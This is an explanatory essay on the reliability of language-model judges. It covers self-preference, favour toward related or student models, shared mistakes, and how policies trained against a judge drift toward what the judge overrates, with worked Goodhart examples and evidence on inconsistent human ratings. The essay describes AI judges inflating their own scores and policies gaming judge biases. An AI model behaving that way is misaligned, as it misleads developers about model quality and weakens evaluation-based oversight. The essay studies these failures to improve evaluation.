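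The news summaries are a more extreme case. On one dataset, GPT-4 picked its own worse summaries 47.2% of the time, an excess of −22.8 points. But its substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, Hermes 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3, all released more than a year after GPT-4. Their losing summaries may well have been better than GPT-4's, so the result is poor evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

Another problem is that the substitute may contain a different mistake. If the judge answered Sydney and the substitute is Melbourne, the judge may reject Melbourne because it doesn't match its own conclusion. That would look like self-preference even if the judge would accept Sydney from anyone. Roytburg and colleagues ran another version in which the substitute had to reach the same wrong final answer. Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points here too, while Qwen2.5-32B's hardly changed and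 Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. Agreement with their own conclusion therefore can't explain the whole excess, at least for these judges.

Substitutes can also come from the same model family as the judge. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen models, subtracting its preference for another Qwen model's answer hides part of the bias. Roytburg and colleagues report that removing substitutes from the judge's family made little difference to the overall results.

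On open-ended tasks, the reference labels come from a gold panel of models, whose agreement with one another was only 0.60 to 0.68 after correction for chance. If the panel undervalues a judge's style, it will label some of that judge's better answers as worse, and the judge will appear biased when it correctly prefers them. Swapping in another model's answer doesn't fix this unless that answer has the same style.

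The judges are also old. Most belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 generations, and the OpenAI models are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best evidence on newer models comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different method. The study had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. For each answer, it compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

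All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Poor judging could account for some of this. A judge that ranked at random would place every model's answers at 4.5 on average, which is too high for a weak model. Qwen3.8-27B wrote the lowest-ranked answers, so a little random error could easily produce its self-preference of 0.32 places. At the other end of the ranking, Claude Opus 5 almost always put its own answers first, while the other judges put them around second. If they really were the best, the other judges' mistakes could only push them down, and Opus would appear biased even though its ranking was correct.

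GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers is harder to attribute to poor judging. Its win rate implies that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Random error would have moved Sol's ranking of its answers towards the middle, where the other judges had placed them. Either Sol is biased towards its own answers, or it detects merit in them that seven other models miss. A blinded review by doctors could help to settle this, but it wasn't finished when the paper appeared.

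### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

A judge that works through a problem first might detect its own mistake. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges that reasoned step by step picked their own wrong answers less often, and that models trained to reason at length picked them least often.

The results are less consistent under Roytburg and colleagues' control. On MATH500, reasoning raised Qwen2.5-14B's excess from −2.8 to 18.4 points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 9.4 to 18.9, but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's from 12.4 to 8.3. On MMLU, the excess fell for all five judges tested, with Llama-3.3-70B's dropping from 23.3 to 9.7. Yet four of these less partial judges picked their own wrong answers more often than before, some slightly and others considerably.

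These before-and-after comparisons are rough, because the runs with reasoning covered many more wrong answers. Yang and colleagues also got a mixed result when they asked four judges with strong self-preference to explain their reasoning before choosing between answers of equal quality. The bias sometimes rose slightly.

### Ranking models and training them

Whether the distinction matters depends on what the judge is for. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. A model that is right a share a of the time then gets a score of

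a + (1 − a) × f.

If the judge accepts 40% of every model's wrong answers (f = 0.4), a model that is right 50% of the time scores 70% and one that is right 65% of the time scores 79%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, but the order stays the same. If the weaker model is the judge and accepts 65% of its own wrong answers but still 40% of the other model's, its score rises to 82.5% and it overtakes the better model. Accepting wrong answers at the same rate for every model therefore makes differences harder to see, but only the judge's extra acceptance of its own wrong answers changes the ranking.

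*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, had this problem with its panel of three judges, two of which were also among the models being ranked. Its creators used the other judges' scores as a control, much as Mikhailov and colleagues did. One of the judges being ranked, GPT-5.6 Sol, placed GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same developer, second of nine, while the other two judges both placed it fourth. The creators couldn't tell whether this was favouritism or an honest disagreement about quality, and called Luna's combined ranking the least trustworthy number in the study.

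If a model learns from its own verdicts, training rewards every wrong answer it accepts, whether the cause is favouritism, ignorance or chance. Llama-3.3-70B picked its own wrong answers on MMLU 65.4% of the time. Removing all of the excess due to favouritism would lower that to 42.1%, so training would still often reward errors.

A developer might therefore need different judges for the two jobs. Qwen2.5-0.5B was almost perfectly impartial on AlpacaEval, but its verdicts were nearly random, so a model trained on them would learn almost nothing. Qwen2.5-32B showed the most self-preference of the six Qwen judges, but it picked its own answer over a better one less than half as often as Qwen2.5-0.5B did.

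## Why does a judge favour its own text, and does the favour reach related models?

The instructions for an AI judge normally leave out who wrote each answer, so a judge that favours its own text must be reacting to something in the text. It might recognise its own writing, or it might favour the kind of text it tends to produce, in which case it should also favour similar text from other models. A developer can avoid bias from the first cause by picking a different judge, but not necessarily bias from the second.

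### Does the judge recognise its own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models recognise their own summaries of news articles. They took 1,000 articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include human-written summaries, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise them too. They then showed each model its own summary next to one from another source and asked, in separate runs, which one it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models.

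The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using half of the articles, and tested them on the rest. Both models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. Training on one collection had a similar effect when the models were tested on the other. Better writing can't explain the rise, because judges chose the trained models' summaries over the original models' only 46% of the time on average.

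Panickssery and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on unrelated questions, such as how long the summaries were or how many vowels they contained. These versions fell on the same line, so recognition and preference moved together whatever the training was about. This evidence is weaker than it seems because both scores average over the two orders of the summaries, so a model that always picks the first one gets 50% on each. Before training, Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the order changed. Any training that made it attend to the summaries could have moved both scores away from 50% together.

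Self-recognition also doesn't easily explain Llama 2's answers. Even before training, the more confident it was that it had written a summary, the more it preferred that summary. The rank correlation on XSUM was 0.73, against 0.41 for GPT-3.5, although Llama 2 could hardly tell its own work from another model's. It may have claimed to have written a summary because it already preferred it. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove a cause. Roytburg and colleagues later found no excess self-preference on news summaries under their controls, though they used much newer models in place of the original ones.

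A more recent test has a similar weakness. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output, then calculated self-preference separately for claimed and unclaimed outputs. On code, the judges accepted their own failures at 1.88 times the usual rate when they claimed the output and 0.72 times when they didn't. The difference was smaller for medical advice (1.01 against 0.78), and on IFEval it was within the margin of error (1.16 against 1.09). A judge that claims a program because it looks right will probably also accept its failed tests, so these results don't show that recognition came before self-preference.

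### What happens when the judge is told who wrote the answer?

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by changing the label on an answer and leaving its text alone. Panickssery and colleagues ran a small test of this by swapping the names on the summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary that carried their own name. The swap had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or on Llama 2.

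Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ran a much fuller version with ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and did this 30 times. The models wrote no text of their own, so their writing style couldn't identify them. A simple classifier still identified the right model from its choices 50.7% of the time, about five times the rate expected by chance.

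The same ten models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. For each judge, the team found 40 pairs of sets, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge scored every set again under two labels, one describing it as "your own selection" and the other as the work of "another language model".

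On average, the same set scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own, while its true source changed the score by only 0.02 points. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under another model's. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised sets labelled as their own and lowered sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their "own" sets, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the others. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the others more.

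Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The label's effect on the proposals was small, and it didn't make the judge more generous on every criterion.

These results show that a judge will favour text it believes is its own, but not that it can recognise its own text without a label, and most evaluations don't label the author. Labels are more of a concern when a model reviews and revises its own draft, because the instructions often say who wrote it.

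### Does the judge favour predictable text?

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, because it finds the text easy to predict. Language models write one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and assign a probability to every possible next word. Given any text, whoever wrote it, a model can report how likely it thought each word was. Perplexity summarises those probabilities:

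perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words in turn. Suppose a judge reads a three-word answer and gives the words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The judge was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If the probabilities had been 1/5, 1/10 and 1/20, the perplexity would have been 10. Models mostly write words that they consider likely, so their own text tends to have a low perplexity for them.

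*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested eight judges using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4's verdict matched theirs 94.5% of the time, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

To test predictability, the team sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often the judge and people picked the first one. They could do this for only six of the judges, all open models, because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Low perplexity swayed four of the six more than it swayed people, and whether one of the answers was the judge's own made little difference for those four. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges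 favour familiar text, and that they prefer their own because it is familiar.

One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, doesn't fit this account. It favoured predictable text more than people did, yet it slightly underrated its own answers. The test also didn't include GPT-4, the judge whose behaviour most needed explaining.

To check whether self-preference disappears when a judge finds its own outputs and other models' outputs about equally predictable, Pombal and colleagues sorted the outputs into four groups by how predictable each judge found them. In the most predictable group, the ratio was still 1.48 on code (interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on medical advice and 0.94 on IFEval. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative. Outputs in the same group can still differ in predictability, so familiarity may explain some of the remaining preference on code.

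The link between length and self-preference was clearer on code. The ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. Long programs are harder to check, so a judge may have to rely more on its initial judgment.

The story-ingredient study is further evidence against familiarity as the explanation. Each model's selections should have seemed natural to that model, and without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. But most judges also scored those seven models' selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, average self-preference was 0.003 points. The judges differed a good deal, so the average may hide some that do favour themselves. Choosing ingredients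 is also quite unlike writing an answer, and the study didn't measure perplexity.

### Does the judge repeat its own mistakes?

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, which shares its title with the 2024 paper, suggests a simpler mechanism. To check an answer, a judge has to work out its own, at least implicitly, and compare the two. If the same model wrote the answer, it will often reach the same one again.

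Suppose half of a set of questions contain a trap, and a model falls for the trap 80% of the time but answers the other questions correctly. It gets 40% of the whole set wrong. When the model judges one of its own wrong answers, the question must contain a trap, so it will repeat the mistake and accept the answer 80% of the time. A different judge might also get 40% of the questions wrong, but for unrelated reasons. It would then get about 40% of the trap questions wrong, and would accept the model's wrong answer at most that often, since it may have made a different mistake. Both judges are equally accurate overall, but the first accepts at least twice as many of the model's errors.

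This probably isn't the whole explanation, since some judges in the study by Roytburg and colleagues still picked their own wrong answer more often than another model's answer with the same wrong conclusion. But the mechanism doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, so a judge should also overrate any other model that makes the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested that prediction. They needed a measure of how alike two models are that doesn't rise just because both are accurate. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them even if their mistakes were unrelated: 64% because both are right, and another 1.3% because both happen to choose the same wrong option. The measure is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

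similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Unrelated models score 0, and models that always give the same answer score 1. Goel and colleagues used the probabilities the models gave each option, which works the same way but also captures the models' confidence.

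The test used 8,707 difficult questions from 14 subjects. The 39 models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice, which gave their accuracy and similarity, and once in their own words. Nine judges then marked the free answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller, related model, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge rated the weaker model higher.

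For all nine judges, a model's similarity to the judge correlated with the score it received, at between 0.35 and 0.65 after allowing for the model's accuracy. Similarity therefore predicts inflated scores even when the judge and the model come from different developers. The result doesn't show whether judges prefer similar answers or accept wrong answers because they make the same mistakes, but the developer's score is inflated either way.

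### Do judges favour models from the same family?

Some studies of self-preference also tested whether judges favour related models. Mikhailov and colleagues, for example, found this preference in most of their pairings of a judge with a related model.

Pombal and colleagues calculated a family ratio the same way as their self-preference ratio, but using the failures of the judge's relatives. On code, it was clearly above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges. On medical advice, it was clearly above 1 for seven and clearly below 1 for four, the two Llama and two Claude judges. Judges that marked down their own medical answers tended to mark down their relatives' too. Gemma 3 4B, which had given itself almost 11 extra points, also gave its two larger relatives 8.5 and 5.8 extra points.

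GPT-5 had the highest family ratio, at 11.9 on code, but this figure is probably too high. GPT-5 accepted 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 11.9 would mean that it accepted about 22% of the failures of GPT-oss-120B, its one relative in the study. However, GPT-5 accepted 38% of its own failures, and a head-to-head comparison in the same paper shows that it was 5.5 times as likely to accept these as GPT-oss-120B's, which puts the rate for GPT-oss-120B at about 7%. The family ratio is defined to exclude the judge's own answers, but including them would reconcile the two figures, because the average of 38% and 7% is about 22%.

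A rate of 7% is still nearly four times the rate for unrelated models. But the same kind of comparison puts GPT-5's rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 6%, and for medical advice GPT-5 treated GPT-oss-120B and the unrelated Qwen 3 235B almost alike. Most of GPT-5's apparent favour for GPT-oss-120B may therefore come from difficulty in catching strong models' mistakes. GPT-oss-120B's favour for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, because it accepted at least 30% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 20% of its own and 3% of unrelated models'. Recognising its own writing can't explain this, though GPT-5's failures may have been unusually subtle.

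### Do judges favour models trained on their writing?

Models can also be related through their training data. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, and may then use the stronger model or a relative of it as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave the resulting bias its name. The judge overrates the new model because that model learned from text written by the judge or a related model.

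The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of each of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. Both students started as base models, with no earlier training as assistants, to reduce the chance that they had already learned from another model's answers. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged the students' answers to two sets of requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, by comparing them with each other.

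The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o as judge gives its student 64% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 36%. The average is 50%, and 64% is 28% higher than 50%, so the score is 28%.

| Pair of writers, who also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
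|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A high score doesn't show which judge is biased. In the example, Gemini gave the other student 36% of the wins and its own student 64%. GPT-4o's student might really deserve 64%, in which case only Gemini is biased, even though both judges look equally partial. All the high scores in the table involve Gemini, so its unusual taste alone could explain them. The near-zero scores show only that GPT-4o and Llama agreed, which could mean that both are fair or that they like the same things.

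Human ratings give some support for a real bias. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, trained on the output of GPT-4 or a related model. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points. The study had no unrelated judge for comparison, so some of that gap could come from a preference that many judges share.

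The researchers then varied how closely the writer and the judge were related, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

- When the writer was also the judge, the score was 23.6%.
- When a model trained on the judge's text wrote the answers for a new student, the score was still 19.3% to 22.3%, so the effect survived a second round of copying.
- When the judges were close relatives of the writers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), the score fell to 8.9%.
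- With older relatives (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro), it was 2.8%. These were also weaker judges, and more random verdicts would shrink the score too.

The training method also mattered. In one version, the students started from human-written examples and then learned only from the judge's choices between pairs of their own answers, which is closer to AI feedback, and the score was 5.2%. A student seems to pick up much more from imitating a judge's text than from one round of its verdicts. Mixing in other data diluted the effect, but the score rose steadily with the share of text from the judge, with no clear safe level.

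Judges don't seem to favour their students' answers because they recognise them. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing, or worse. Yet a small text classifier could tell with 82.4% accuracy which of the three writers had taught a student, so the answers carried a trace of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Changing the wording alone had less effect. Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that style and the judge's later training influence self-preference.

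### How can a developer choose an independent judge?

Choosing a judge from outside the policy's model family is a sensible first step, but it isn't enough, because a policy from one company may have learned from another company's model, and developers rarely publish what they trained on. The judge can't be relied on to detect the connection. A separate classifier might detect it if the developer has samples from the possible source models.

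Developers can also compare mistakes directly by giving the policy and each candidate judge the same questions with known answers. They can then look for a judge that is accurate and whose mistakes overlap little with the policy's. Accuracy matters because a weak judge, even from an unrelated family, will make many errors of its own. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity generally swayed small judges more than large ones. When they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models improved more on tasks where the two differed more, so a judge with different knowledge may also be more useful for training.

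Such judges may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even after allowing for accuracy. Pombal and colleagues also found shared mistakes when they looked at criteria that all twelve models had failed. The right verdict was always "fail", so judges could agree beyond chance only by wrongly passing the same cases. Five judges from five developers did so, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on code. Taking a majority vote of a panel doesn't correct mistakes that most of its members make.

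Comparing mistakes also works only on tasks with right answers. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics and more on writing and programming. A judge could make few of the same errors as the policy in mathematics and still favour the same kinds of essay.

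## What does agreement with people prove about a judge?

A judge's agreement with people on a validation set shows only how well it judges the answers in that set, and training produces different answers. A judge can match people on 99% of validation pairs and later approve a new policy that people like no more than the old one, or even less.

### Why a good average may not last

Agreement is an average over different kinds of answers. If a share w₁ of the validation pairs are of one kind, and the judge agrees with people on a share a₁ of those, and so on for k kinds, then

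agreement = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ.

A judge's agreement with people is an average over the validation answers, so doing badly on a rare kind of answer barely lowers it. How rare each kind is depends on which models wrote those answers. When a developer then trains a policy to score well with the judge, the policy can gain the most by producing the kinds of answers that the judge overrates. Those kinds become common, and the old average no longer describes the judge's performance, even though the judge hasn't changed. Picking the answers that the judge scores highest from a large batch has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a shift from the distribution of responses on which developers collect feedback to a new one defined by the optimised policy.

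*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses the term "transport failure" for cases where the prompts stay the same but a new policy writes different kinds of responses, and the judge's biases about style, length or its own text affect their scores differently. A judge's agreement with people on a validation set can therefore be misleading even when the prompts are perfectly representative.

### A judge that agrees with people 99% of the time

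Suppose people can score the quality of every answer exactly, and the difference between their scores for two answers to the same prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge gives the same scores, except that it adds 0.5 to any answer in a certain style, such as one that ends with a reassuring summary. This is the judge's taste, a stable preference that human raters don't share.

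In 5% of the validation pairs, exactly one answer has the style. The judge agrees with people on all the other pairs, because the bonus goes to both answers or to neither. When only one answer has the style, the judge gets the pair wrong if that answer is worse by less than 0.5, since the bonus then lifts it past the better answer. If D is the styled answer's lead in human quality, the probability of this is

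P(−0.5 < D < 0) = Φ(0.5) − Φ(0) = 0.691 − 0.500 = 0.191,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The judge therefore disagrees with people on 0.05 × 0.191, or about 1%, of the validation pairs. Its agreement is 99%.

The developer now trains a policy with this judge until every answer has the style. Suppose nothing else changes, so people find the new answers as good as the old ones and prefer the new answer in 50% of pairs. The judge prefers the new answer whenever D is above −0.5, which happens in 69% of pairs. (A few old answers would also have had the style, but they lower this figure by only about half a point.) The developer therefore sees a clear win over the old model when using a judge with 99% agreement, even though people see no improvement.

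New human ratings might not reveal the problem. The judge is still right about the new pairs except when D lies between −0.5 and 0, so it agrees with people on 81% of them. Zheng and colleagues found the same level of agreement between two people, so a developer who uses human agreement as the benchmark would pass the judge again.

The fall from 99% to 81% should make a developer suspicious, but random error in real raters' scores would make the measured fall smaller. If that error were large enough that two raters agreed 81% of the time, the judge's measured agreement would fall only from about 86% to 79%.

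### Who gains from the disagreements?

The drift shows up once the developer checks which side the disagreements favour. A signed measure does this:

signed difference = (judge's win rate for the new policy) − (people's win rate for the new policy).

This signed difference is the excess preference from the studies of self-preference, with the new policy's answers in place of the judge's own. In the example it is +19 points, because all the disagreements favour the new policy. A judge that made as many mistakes at random would favour each policy in half of them, so its signed difference would be zero.

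| Pairs and judge | Agreement | First or new answer wins, by the judge | First or new answer wins, by people | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation pairs, judge with the style bonus | 99% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| New policy against old, judge with the style bonus | 81% | 69% | 50% | +19 points |
| New policy against old, judge with random errors | 81% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The table's top row shows why the developer has to measure this on the new policy's own answers. In the validation pairs, the style is equally likely to appear on either side, so the judge's mistakes cancel out.

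In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) call the signed difference "judge bias" and prove that a judge with agreement r can have a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction, as long as the policy's true score leaves enough room. The style example reaches that limit, with 81% agreement and a bias of 19 points. Since a judge could overrate one model and underrate another, agreement alone guarantees that the judge ranks them correctly only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 38 points at 81% agreement. To separate two models that are 2 points apart, a judge would need more than 99% agreement on each. This is a worst case, and many judges will do better, but you can't tell which ones from their agreement alone.

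*Causal Judge Evaluation* turns the signed measure into a test. For each new policy, the developer takes the human scores, subtracts the scores predicted from the judge's verdicts, and checks whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, the developer has to recalibrate the judge or stop reporting how good the policy is.

Once people have rated the answers, it takes little extra work to report whether a judge tends to be too lenient or too harsh. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes two judges of the sources that a research agent cites. One checked whether a source supported a claim. It matched the human rater on 80.0% of pairs and was too lenient in seven of its nine mistakes. The other checked relevance. It matched on 77.8% and was too harsh in all ten of its mistakes. The two judges had almost the same agreement with the rater, but their signed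 differences were roughly +11 and −22 points (positive means too lenient). With one rater and only 48 pairs, both differences are very uncertain.

### When an imperfect judge works well

Some flaws in a judge do little harm, unlike the one in the style example. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a prompt, and their human quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores each answer by its quality plus a normally distributed error, which is independent of quality and has a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge then picks the answer with the highest score.

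The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, so the winning score is on average about 2.80 above the mean. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the scores, so the winner's expected quality is 0.8 × 2.80 = 2.24 above the mean. The remaining 0.56 is luck, but 80% of the gain in score is real, and a perfect judge would have reached only 2.51.

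This judge would agree with people on about 85% of pairs. It is much less accurate on its validation set than the judge with the style bonus, but it leads to a real improvement because its errors are random for each answer, so a policy can't learn to produce them. A policy can collect the style bonus on every answer because the bonus is the same every time.

Goodhart's law is the usual summary of such problems. In Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The calculation shows that this is too strong as a general rule. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, use a finer division by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who separated four ways for a measure to fail:

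- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors, as in the best-of-100 calculation.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes answers into a range where the score no longer follows quality.
- Causal: the policy changes something that raises the score without raising quality, such as the style.
- Adversarial: someone games the score on purpose.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn that the symptoms alone don't identify the type. An inflated score could come from any of them.

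Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version of the optimistic result for reinforcement learning that penalizes moving away from the starting model. Relaxing the penalty can raise quality without limit, but their proof requires the judge's error to be both independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast.

When a judge's errors are heavy-tailed, very large mistakes are rare but still common enough that a wide search is likely to find one. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the judge is perfect except for a bug that adds 10 points to one answer in a thousand. With 100 answers to choose from, the bug usually doesn't appear, and the winner's expected quality is about 2.3 above average. With 1,000 answers, at least one is likely to trigger the bug, and the expected quality falls to about 1.4. In the fully heavy-tailed case, where larger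 errors are always possible, Kwa and colleagues prove that the quality of the selected answers eventually falls back to the average as the search widens.

The penalty doesn't prevent this, because a policy can very rarely write an extremely overrated answer, which barely changes its overall behaviour but greatly raises its average score. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in one small and one medium-sized reward model and mostly found scores that looked normal, including on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. That is reassuring about those two models, but the team thinks real errors probably aren't independent of quality. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 can't make an unlimited error, but it can still give a bad answer a 10.

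A policy may also have to give up quality to gain style. Suppose the reassuring summary takes up space that used to hold useful content, and quality as rated by people falls by 0.3 on average. People now prefer the new answer in only 38% of pairs and the judge prefers it in 58%, yet their agreement is still 80%. The judge will score the new answers higher on average as long as the loss in quality is smaller than its bonus of 0.5, so training can continue to drift towards what the judge rewards and away from what people value.

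Repeated rounds of training can turn a useful judge into a poor one. In the best-of-100 calculation, the real share of the gain is

σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(error)),

where σ² is the variance among the answers to choose from. As a policy improves, its answers may come to differ less in quality, while the judge's errors stay as large as before. With an error of 0.5, the real share falls from 80% to 50% when the standard deviation of quality drops from 1 to 0.5, and to 20% when it drops to 0.25. Each round would still help a little if the errors were truly random. If they come from features that the policy can learn, the policy carries them into the next round. How much of this happens in practice is a matter for experiments, such as those under "Can training find wrong answers that a judge accepts?"

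### How solid are the human ratings?

The calculations so far treat human ratings as the truth. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that matching human ratings doesn't make a judge valid if the ratings themselves aren't valid. They also cite evidence that correlation with people can look artificially high when the raters are very uncertain. People and judges can also be given different tasks. For SummEval, a standard set of human-rated summaries, people scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Researchers have since compared those ratings with scores from judges that used other definitions of fluency, scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one or two summaries at a time.

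Some ratings may not reflect a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people around the world, one person rated the same exchange of greetings three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

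These are extreme cases, but inconsistency was common. On three pairs of PluriHarms requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this partly to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, which are answers people give without having an opinion, and partly to preferences people form on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

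Random inconsistency would lower a judge's agreement but leave the signed difference about right, because the errors would cancel out. They didn't cancel out in PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, though removing any large group would reverse some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether training on the filtered ratings gives a better model. They also argue that carelessness can't fully explain the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

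Raters can also change their standards as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool that builds automatic graders from a person's own grades. The participants graded a model's lists of names and other entities found in tweets. Two of them began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. One of the two also mentioned giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this change in standards "criteria drift". They doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people adjusted them to the outputs they saw.

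The study was small and covered one task, but criteria drift makes later checks harder to interpret. When people disagree with the judge about a new policy's answers, the policy may be exploiting a flaw in the judge, or the people may have changed their standards. A developer can help distinguish these explanations by having people re-rate some old answers alongside the new ones and checking whether the old answers' ratings have changed.

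For other questions, more than one verdict is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a comment that is toxic in one cultural context and harmless in another. Most validation still makes raters choose one option. Suppose 60 of 100 comments have a clear answer and the other 40 could go either way, but people always label those 40 "not toxic" when forced to choose. A judge that gets 10 of the clear cases wrong but also labels all 40 ambiguous comments "not toxic" scores 90% agreement. A judge that gets every clear case right but labels half of the ambiguous comments "toxic" scores 80%. Standard validation would rank the first judge higher, even though it is the only one that made real mistakes.

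Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. In the final version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new one.

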